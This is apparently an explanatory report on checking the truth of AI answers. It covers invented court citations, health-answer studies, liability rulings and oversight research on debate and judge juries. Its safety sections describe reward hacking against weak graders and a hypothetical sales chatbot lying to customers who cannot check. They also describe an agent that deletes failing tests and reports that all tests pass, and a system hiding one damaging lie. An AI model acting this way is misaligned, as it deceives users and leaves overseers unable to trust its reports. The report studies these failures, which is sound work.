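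A lenient checker might also strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

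Developers could adapt the method to factuality by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which false claims a checker catches. If the copies made different kinds of errors, the model's accuracy would depend partly on which errors it expected the checker to catch.

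## What happens in medicine, law and news when answers go unchecked?

Even a well-trained model makes some false claims, and without a checker, users have to catch them. Experiments suggest that many users don't check, even when checking takes one click. The next person who receives the answer then has to catch the error. In court, that person is often an opposing lawyer, who has a strong incentive to check. By late November 2026, one researcher had counted 2,334 court cases involving material that AI had invented. Patients and voters rarely have an opponent who checks what they read, so researchers know less about how often wrong answers harm them. German courts have begun to hold companies responsible for false claims that their AI systems write.

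### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation has a fixed format, with the parties' names and usually a volume and page number, so a chatbot can easily produce a convincing one for a case that never existed. Looking up a citation in a legal database takes a minute or two, so invented cases are among the easiest chatbot errors to catch. They reach a judge only when nobody on the filing side has checked the citation.

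Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025. Charlotin's published database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, typically fake citations, and some in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. The database doesn't include invented citations that no judge noticed.

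Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November. About 60 per cent of those cases are from 2026, but the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a rate that would bring it to about 200 by the end of December. Some of that drop may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent decisions.

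Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and says of the total, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

Other research also suggests that invented cases are rare, or at least hard to find. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) searched millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025 for "invalid" case citations and found no spike. One explanation they offer is that people often make citation errors. If lawyers have always mistyped volume numbers, a modest number of AI inventions won't stand out among the other invalid citations.

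The two findings are compatible. By Charlotin's quarterly figures, about 940 cases worldwide date from before 2026. Even if the researchers' data had included all of them, they would have made up fewer than one in 2,000 filings. The data also end in 2025, so they exclude the year in which Charlotin recorded most of the cases.

A barrister's running list of UK cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in late October. It includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

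### Real cases with false descriptions

A database search shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read the decision to find out whether it supports the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, where this distinction mattered. In January, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief included made-up quotations and rules of law. Within a day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version.

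The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, and the defendants then had to write to the court again. A checker that only confirmed that the cases existed and the quotations were genuine could have passed the second version, although it still misstated the law. In Fan and colleagues' test of chatbots with web search, most of the failures on research questions also apparently involved citing a real source that didn't support the claim.

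People who use specialised legal software still need to read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Those systems have probably improved since. However, the lawyers and self-represented litigants who submitted hallucinated material had most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

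### What courts do about it

Judges have responded mainly by penalising lawyers who failed to check. In September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance coverage dispute and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge found the lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (what a court decided in a case) in three filings.

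The lawyer had at least three chances to search a database and find the problem. The mistake also affected other people. The plaintiffs lost a lawyer in the middle of their case, and the opposing lawyers had to deal with law that didn't exist.

Some courts now state the duty to check explicitly. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one southern US state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". As worded, the rule covers citations from any source, which is sensible because people don't always know when they are relying on AI.

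In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian reported on 3 November 2026 that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. A rule only for people who choose to use a chatbot might not have covered the prosecutor.

Rules like these make a lawyer vouch that someone has checked, but they don't provide a way to check. This works as long as the lawyer has access to legal databases and a career to protect. Many of the people involved have neither. The Guardian reports that most of this year's AI errors in British proceedings came from people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. The threat of being removed as counsel doesn't apply to them, and they may not know where to look up a judgment.

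### Health answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a new medicine usually reads the answer alone. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

In June 2026, a news report stated that a fifth of the medical answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". The figure comes from a study in the journal *BMJ Open*, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the method. In February 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek 50 questions each and got 250 answers. Each chatbot got ten questions on each of cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

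The researchers picked these subjects because misinformation about them was already common. They based the questions on things people often ask and on familiar false claims, and worded them to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice. One such question might be "Which supplements cure arthritis?" (an invented example), which assumes that some do. A good answer has to reject that assumption first.

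The researchers counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead an ordinary user to ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. They rated 30 per cent of the answers somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic.

Chatbots gave far more highly problematic answers to open-ended questions than to closed ones (40 of roughly 50). Closed questions often had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus, while open-ended questions typically asked for a list. This likely explains the difference, since each item on a list is another chance to include something wrong.

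The 20 per cent therefore does not measure how often chatbots give dangerous advice in everyday use. The researchers acknowledge that their adversarial approach may have overstated the problem. But people who have read a false claim online do ask leading questions, so the test isn't unrealistic for them.

The answers also gave users little reason to check them and little help in doing so. They sounded confident and had few caveats, and the chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions. The references averaged 40 per cent for completeness, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The answers were about as hard to read as a text for college graduates.

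### Newer chatbots on medical questions

The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* study are nearly two years old. Tests of newer ones have found fewer dangerous answers, although these tests were small and didn't include questions meant to mislead the models.

One of them, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covered injuries to a piece of cartilage in the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, and none met the researchers' criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Each chatbot answered only 11 questions, so one that gets a fifth of such questions wrong would still have about a 9 per cent chance of making no errors.

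*Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* compared 100 answers from five models with medical guidelines. No answer contained harmful advice or directly contradicted the guidelines. ChatGPT averaged 2.63 and Gemini 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 3 for agreement with the guidelines. Gemini and Kimi, a Chinese model, left out key information more often than the other three models. A fact checker that judges one claim at a time would have missed those omissions.

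A careful patient would use a chatbot's references to check its answer, but these references remain a weak point. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of invented references ranged from 18 to 50 per cent for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10 to 58 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions. A patient who searches for an invented paper will find nothing and may become suspicious, but one who doesn't search may trust the answer more because it has references.

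The same paper cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that used questions from patients seeking advice, which is closer to ordinary use than the *BMJ Open* questions. It tested older models, including GPT-4o. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6 per cent for Claude to 43.2 per cent for Llama, and the share of unsafe ones from 5 to 13 per cent. The medical journal editorial describes how chatbots from the same four developers failed, for example by recommending that infants drink water and by leaving out emergency precautions related to miscarriage.

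All of these studies graded answers but didn't follow patients to see who acted on a bad answer, who asked a doctor first, and who would have found worse advice elsewhere. So they can't show how many people chatbots have harmed, or whether chatbots do more harm than the web searches they replace. Even rare harm is worth taking seriously because chatbots have so many users. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, 23,000 of ChatGPT's health users would act on a dangerous answer each week.

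### Civic facts that change

Full Fact has also tested chatbots on questions that a citizen might ask. Its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is the first from a benchmark that asks leading models the same questions every day. After ten weeks, staff had manually labelled repeated answers to 22 questions, including simple factual queries and questions about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

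They scored the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources and communicates uncertainty.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the model recognises when it may not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the same question gets materially the same answer over time and in different wordings.
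- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. This looks much better than the 35 per cent in NewsGuard's test, but that test was a year older and used some leading prompts. Full Fact's questions are probably closer to what most people type.

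The failures often involved time and place. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that this has consequences when the facts concern people's rights or entitlements. Someone who reads last year's income limit for a benefit may wrongly conclude that they earn too much and never apply.

Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Prescription charges are one example, though Full Fact's questions may not have covered them. Patients in England usually pay for a prescription, and patients in Scotland don't. The claim "You have to pay a fixed charge for each prescription" is true for a reader in England, and an official website supports it. A checker would pass the claim unless it had the reader's location or required the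 answer to say which country it applied to.

Full Fact also found inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Daily testing can expose this kind of error, but a user who asks only once wouldn't notice it.

### Whether users notice

Checking an answer properly can take about an hour, as it did for Fan and colleagues' postgraduate students, and users may see no reason to check an answer that is well written.

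McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an online experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that tested the effects of conversational style and of offering a way to check answers. The researchers told 477 participants they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave an incorrect answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

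People found the conversational version more credible, even when the answer was absurd. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers think this is because a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement.

The experiment also varied what participants could do about a doubtful answer. Some had no way to verify it. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, or a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. Another group had to click the button.

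The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it. The warning notices in today's chatbots are much more like the icon than the button, so they may not lower trust either.

The findings about the button call for caution. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so their clicks may partly reflect doubts they already had. Prior suspicion can't explain a fall in trust among people who had to click, but McVerry describes the effect of the optional and mandatory buttons together. Since the assistant's answers were always wrong, the experiment also couldn't show whether the button would make people doubt correct ones.

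A button in a real product would also depend on an imperfect checker. Suppose half of users click it, and the checker flags 64 per cent of unsupported claims, as the best checkers in the EAVer comparison did. If clicking has nothing to do with which claims are wrong, users would be warned about 32 per cent of the unsupported claims they read. Running the check automatically on every answer would double that, at a much higher cost.

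In the 2023 headline study mentioned earlier, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact checks by an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified about 90 per cent of the false headlines, yet on average the checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the AI labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it labelled them "unsure". Current models would label the headlines better, but readers may still take "unsure" as a hint that a claim is true. Many automated checkers give that kind of verdict whenever a search is inconclusive.

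### Who is liable for a wrong answer

Courts punish lawyers for passing on a chatbot's inventions, but they have also held companies responsible for what their chatbots say. An early case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

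Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The ruling makes the company responsible for checking its chatbot's answers, at least those about its own services.

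German law seems to be moving the same way. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a report for insurance brokers, describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. But getting an error corrected can be tedious. In Switzerland, a customer of the phone company GoMo was billed wrongly because of a chatbot error and got 44 francs back only after weeks of dispute, according to Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026). Many people would have given up over such a small sum.

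General-purpose AI answers raise a harder question, because they cover everything on the web and the company behind them can say it is only passing on what others wrote. A Munich court rejected that defence on 28 May in a case against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026).

In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publishing business together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested to people who typed the name. Google's AI overview linked the business to fraud and to "subscription traps", which sign customers up for paid subscriptions without their knowledge. A publishing group and one of its subsidiaries sued, arguing that the AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

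Getting the text changed was slow. The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then complained again through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overview changed, and a later version included a warning not to confuse the business with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

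Google argued that it only ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone told it about an obvious violation. It also cited customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, and said the disputed text was no longer available. The court still prohibited eight of the ten statements the parent company had objected to, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

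Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges distinguished AI summaries from ordinary search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, they reasoned that the summaries use their own wording and contain claims that appear in none of the sources. They also worried that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy, since nobody else had made the false statement.

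The argument about missing sources concerns grounding, which is whether an answer matches its sources. It would not apply if an overview accurately repeated a false claim from a website, although Google would still have written the summary in its own words. A company that wanted to limit its liability might therefore put more effort into checking answers against their sources than into checking whether the sources are true.

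The ruling isn't final. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that Google will appeal and quotes the company as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. But another German court has now taken the same view as the Munich court. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (2026) describes a preliminary injunction from the Regional Court of Aachen that prohibits false claims about a senior hospital doctor in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

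In both Google cases, the people who went to court did so over false claims about themselves. They had a reputation to defend and could show the court exactly what the AI had written. Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own fares. A patient who follows bad advice from a general chatbot is in neither position, and would also have to prove that the answer caused the harm. None of these rulings decides whether that patient could recover damages, and the chatbot's terms and notices usually include a warning to check its answers.

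## Why is the missing checker treated as a safety problem?

The German courts treated each false answer as a wrong done to a particular business or doctor. Some AI safety researchers worry more broadly that if nobody can reliably check what AI systems state, people will struggle to train those systems to be truthful, to supervise their work and to stop their mistakes from spreading. Experiments support part of this argument, especially the claim about training. Nobody has shown that a missing fact checker could lead to a catastrophe, and Jacob Hilton, who asked other researchers to work on the problem, called that research "a gamble".

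### Who calls it a safety problem

Evans and colleagues made their case in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. They worried less about GPT-3's random mistakes than about lies. They define a lie as a false statement that a system produces because it benefits the speaker, with little or no regard for truth, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot to maximise sales, and customers buy more when it tells them that stock is running out. Training will reinforce that claim whether or not it is true. The chatbot might also learn to make the claim only to customers who can't check it, so the people best able to expose the lie would never see it.

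The proposed standard of negligent falsehoods leaves out motive because it would be so hard to prove what a machine intended. An assessor would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the subject, and how much certainty the field demands. For example, it would be a negligent falsehood for a chatbot to tell a user that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol when the leaflet in its input warns against it. If every available source had wrongly called the combination safe, the answer would be false but not negligent.

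Hilton's *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* connects this standard to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It proposes practising on the falsehoods of current language models (LMs) to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Hilton argues that a negligent falsehood is a clear alignment failure because people want the model to avoid it and the model is able to. Hilton's provisional target was a chatbot for which 99.9 per cent of unhedged claims are free of negligent falsehoods. Even at that rate, about 4 per cent of answers with 40 unhedged claims would contain at least one negligent falsehood, if the errors were independent.

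The US standards agency, NIST, also counts false answers as a risk. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists 12 risks of generative AI, including "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination. The profile gives the example of a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Another listed risk is "information integrity", which includes the use of AI for disinformation campaigns. NIST included only risks for which there was already evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems.

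The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers hallucinations in its chapter on malfunctions, under "reliability challenges". It has a separate section on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. The two subjects overlap in one case, where a system with harmful goals might give people false information to keep pursuing them. Both documents classify the false output as the risk. Researchers like Evans and Hilton make the further claim that the lack of a checker is itself a safety problem, based on the arguments below.

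### Damage to shared knowledge

More than a billion people use AI, and some of the answers they get are false. Evans and colleagues point out that a false answer does damage whether or not the user believes it. A user who believes it may act on it, while one who has learned to distrust chatbots will also reject true answers, because they look the same as false ones. If enough people do either, society ends up with more false beliefs or makes poor use of a tool that could have informed it. This argument assumes that many people rely on chatbots, that they can't tell which answers are false, and that the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

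The last premise is the least certain, but a comparison with newspapers gives some reason to take it seriously. A newspaper prints the same mistake for everyone, so a reader who knows better can complain and the paper can print a correction. A chatbot may repeat a mistake in a million private conversations, and few of the users will compare answers.

One objection is that wrong answers are a matter of product quality, which markets and courts already handle. Customers leave an unreliable product, and people who suffer a loss can demand compensation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites an Associated Press article saying that the consulting firm Deloitte would partially refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors. The government had a contract and a document it could examine. Jake Moffatt and the Munich publishers also knew exactly what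 the AI had told people and how it had harmed them.

This remedy works much less well when the harm is spread across many people and each loses little. If a chatbot gives a million voters the wrong crime rate for their city, none of them loses enough money to sue, and most will never find out. The company probably won't lose customers either. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly notes that many harms from AI in general fall on outsiders and that legal liability for them remains unclear. Markets and courts can therefore deal with visible, costly errors, but they give companies little reason to fix errors like the wrong crime rate.

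The size of the damage is still unknown. Evans and colleagues suggest that truthfulness standards could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year by 2030. They assume that such standards would add a small fraction to forecasts of AI's total economic value, so the figure doesn't measure harm. Hilton considers the benefits to society "somewhat speculative". Chatbots may improve public knowledge on balance, since they also correct false beliefs, as AI fact checks did in Renault and colleagues' experiment. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what people learn from chatbots with what they would have learned from reading something else.

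### Training without a reliable score

The argument about training is more technical, and it has better evidence:

1. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its grader rewards.
2. On some questions, the grader can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one.
3. On those questions, training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are true.
4. As models come to know more than their graders, such questions become more common.

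If all four premises hold, developers without a good checker can't reliably train models to be truthful, and may train them to be persuasive instead. Evans and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with a hunter-gatherer who has to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Human graders could be in the same position when an AI system presents a new theory in physics.

The experiments on factuality rewards described earlier support the first three premises, and a newer one also shows the effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model provides the reward.) The only grader was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure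 the results. The scores the grader gave kept rising, but the trained model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The grader also got worse at telling that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak. Without one, the developer would see only the rising scores.

Even measuring how often a system states falsehoods requires a checker. Evans and colleagues note that if a system states a negligent falsehood in one of every 1,000 answers, an evaluator has to examine thousands of answers to estimate the rate. Fan and colleagues' students needed about an hour to check each answer. At that speed, checking 5,000 answers would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work.

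One objection is that models are becoming more accurate without a separate fact checker. The best score on AA-Omniscience rose steeply in about a year, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes hallucinations as generally less likely than before. The objection is strong for everyday questions, since a checker has less to catch as errors become rarer.

But the improvement doesn't refute the argument about training, because AA-Omniscience consists of questions with known answers. Developers can reward a model on similar questions by comparing its answers with a reference, and in mathematics they can check proofs with Lean. The argument predicts progress on such questions. The problem it describes is with questions nobody can score, where progress is also hardest to measure.

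Good habits could carry over from one kind of question to the other. For example, a model that learns to admit ignorance about birthdays may also admit it about an unsettled point of law. Evans and colleagues think that systems trained indirectly may still need direct supervision to stay truthful outside their original task. The argument probably depends mainly on how far truthfulness carries over, which experiments so far haven't settled.

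### Supervising work that people can't check

People who supervise an AI system rely partly on its own account of what it did. If they can't check that account, their approval provides little protection. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, human supervision is hard to scale when a system works faster than people can review its work or does tasks outside their expertise.

Both problems arise as AI does more of the research on AI. A researcher who receives one AI-written experiment report a week can rerun the experiment and read the code. With 200 reports a day, the researcher barely has time to read the summaries. If a report wrongly states that a new model passed a safety test, the company could release the model because of that claim.

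Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using the proposed methods in production. It also identifies no research on extending human oversight to the huge volume of code and experiments that automated research could produce.

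Ordinary chatbot users face a smaller version of the problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares their situation to *consultancy*, an experimental set-up in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. In earlier experiments, judges did worse with one adviser than with two who disagreed. But the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and chatbots are right more often than that, so the disadvantage is probably smaller in everyday use.

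### Having two models argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, the best-known answer to the supervision problem. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. For example, one model might argue that a bridge design is safe, while the other points to a line in the calculations that uses the wrong strength for the steel. The judge can look up the correct strength without knowing how to design a bridge.

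*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. In debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic.

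| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvement among people is encouraging but easy to overrate. Guessing between two statements would be right 50 per cent of the time, so 58 per cent is still weak for a fact checker. The debate group also started below 50 per cent, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50 if some members had simply guessed again at random. The group with one adviser could not have improved this way. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement after the debate, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

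How much debate helps a judge model seems to depend on which model criticises which. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models, where the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and it rejected about as many correct ones as before.

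Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two combinations, the judge tended to treat the critic's opinion as evidence in itself and checked less on its own. Elasky and colleagues caution that five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

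Debate can also provide the reward in training. In another version of their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both solver and critic. The weaker judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept a solution six times, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic earned a higher reward by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise have missed.

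With the critic, the judge's performance stayed much steadier, and the solver kept its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained with the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers, though that gap was less than five points.

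The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which can leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

These results suggest that debate is useful for finding a faulty step in an argument. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, code and logic, where the judge can see everything needed to settle the question. But claims about the world often depend on outside sources. If both debaters rely on the same false news article, neither has a reason to challenge it.

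### Using more judges

Another proposal is to combine many AI evaluators. Evans and colleagues imagine evaluators built by different developers with different training data, so that their biases mostly cancel out. They acknowledge that this works only if the evaluators' errors are independent.

Kohli's nine judges fell well short of that. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found even higher error correlations, of 0.94 to 0.97, in juries of only Qwen3 models. By Kohli's formula, nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent votes. Mixed juries also did worse than if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small judge models, the best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 per cent.

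Discussion between judges doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' experiments with groups of similar judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up their initial answer if it was right than if it was wrong. The opposite happened in more diverse groups.

Evans and colleagues consider a different method more promising for claims that people can't evaluate alone. A person evaluates a difficult claim with the help of many copies of the current AI system, each of which might examine one part of the evidence. Developers train the next system to imitate these assisted evaluations, and the person then repeats the process with copies of that system, which could help them judge harder claims. But if the assistants all miss the same kind of error, the next system will learn to miss it too.

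### True statements that mislead

A better checker would still leave a gap in supervision, because true statements can mislead, as in the earlier drug trial example. If a coding agent deletes the two tests that failed and then reports, "All 40 tests pass," a fact checker should accept that sentence because it is true.

Evans and colleagues distinguish *narrow* truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from *broad* truthfulness, which also means not misleading people with true ones. They propose standards for the narrow kind because evaluators can define and test it more precisely. They made this compromise deliberately, so the objection is correct about what their standards cover.

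One partial solution is to ask follow-up questions, a technique called truthfulness amplification. The supervisor could ask the agent whether it had removed any tests, or whether an independent reviewer would find its report misleading. If the agent must answer truthfully, it can't hide the deletion for long. But the supervisor, or a program acting for them, still has to come up with the right question. Something also has to check the reply, which for a question about deleted tests means examining the code's change history.

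Averages can also hide deception. A system might assign 90 per cent confidence to ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one clearly false. Its confidence would match its accuracy perfectly, but it could have chosen the false statement to do the most damage. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who builds a reputation for honesty to get away with a single important lie. A checker with a low overall error rate gives little protection against such a system if the important lie is among the claims it misses.

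### Agents that act before anyone reads

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. The safety argument about agents also has four premises:

1. An agent chooses its next action partly on the basis of statements that it or another model has written.
2. Some of those statements are false.
3. No person reads them before the agent acts.
4. Some actions are hard to undo.

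A low error rate can still cause problems in a long task. If a task depends on 50 claims, each with a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how one error can spread. A lead agent writing a literature review gives parts of the work to other agents and combines their results. If one of them invents a finding, the lead agent may build the whole review on it. Agents based on the same model could also share a blind spot that keeps them from noticing the mistake.

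There is little direct evidence of agents causing harm by acting on false claims. None of the examples in the report's table of documented failures shows this. The clearest harm by an agent in the table is a privacy breach caused by a mistake in using tools, in which the agent sent a user's private image to an outside tool. The Air Canada case, which the table lists as a hallucination, comes closest, but there a person read the false claim and bought the ticket. The report also describes the evidence for errors spreading between deployed agents as limited.

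Agents get some correction from their surroundings. If a coding agent tries to install a software module that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent can try something else. (An attacker could exploit such mistakes by publishing a harmful module under a name that models often invent.) But an agent that orders the wrong replacement part gets a normal confirmation and may not learn of the mistake until the part arrives. A checker would be most valuable in cases like this, where the action succeeds even though the claim behind it is false.

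A mediocre checker could make matters worse, though, if companies trust it too much. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 20 of them based on false claims, and a human reviewer catches half, so ten mistakes get through. The company replaces the reviewer with a checker that misses 36 per cent of such claims, like the best ones in the EAVer comparison, and the number falls to about seven. Because of this improvement, the company lets the agent take 10,000 actions a month. Even though the checker catches a larger share of false claims than the reviewer did, about 72 mistakes now get through each month.

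The danger is greater because people don't always correct an AI system's mistakes. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, people were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A checker's approval could easily make them even less likely to do so, although the experiment didn't test this.

Evans and colleagues accept that more trust could make the remaining falsehoods more harmful. They expect the drop in regular small harms to outweigh the rise in rare large ones, and they recommend extra precautions when the stakes are high. For an agent, a sensible precaution would be to let the checker block any action but require a person's approval for irreversible ones. This limits the damage from false confidence, but the agent loses some of the speed that made it attractive.

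### Who would decide what is true

A checker has to rely on some authority, and whoever controls that authority gains influence over what people read. A government could require every chatbot to pass an official checker and then have the checker mark criticism of government policies as false. Evans and colleagues treat this as a serious danger.

Another worry is that a checker could entrench honest mistakes. In 1930, a checker that followed the consensus among geologists would have marked the claim that continents move as false. If every chatbot had used that checker, the theory's supporters would have found it harder to get a hearing.

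To reduce these dangers, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems present unconventional theories, as long as they do so truthfully. They would also avoid tying new verdicts too closely to old ones and would aim the rules at egregious falsehoods, so that reasonable people can still disagree. The rules would apply only to AI systems, not to human speech. These safeguards would help against accidental errors, but a government that wanted to use the checker for propaganda could ignore them.

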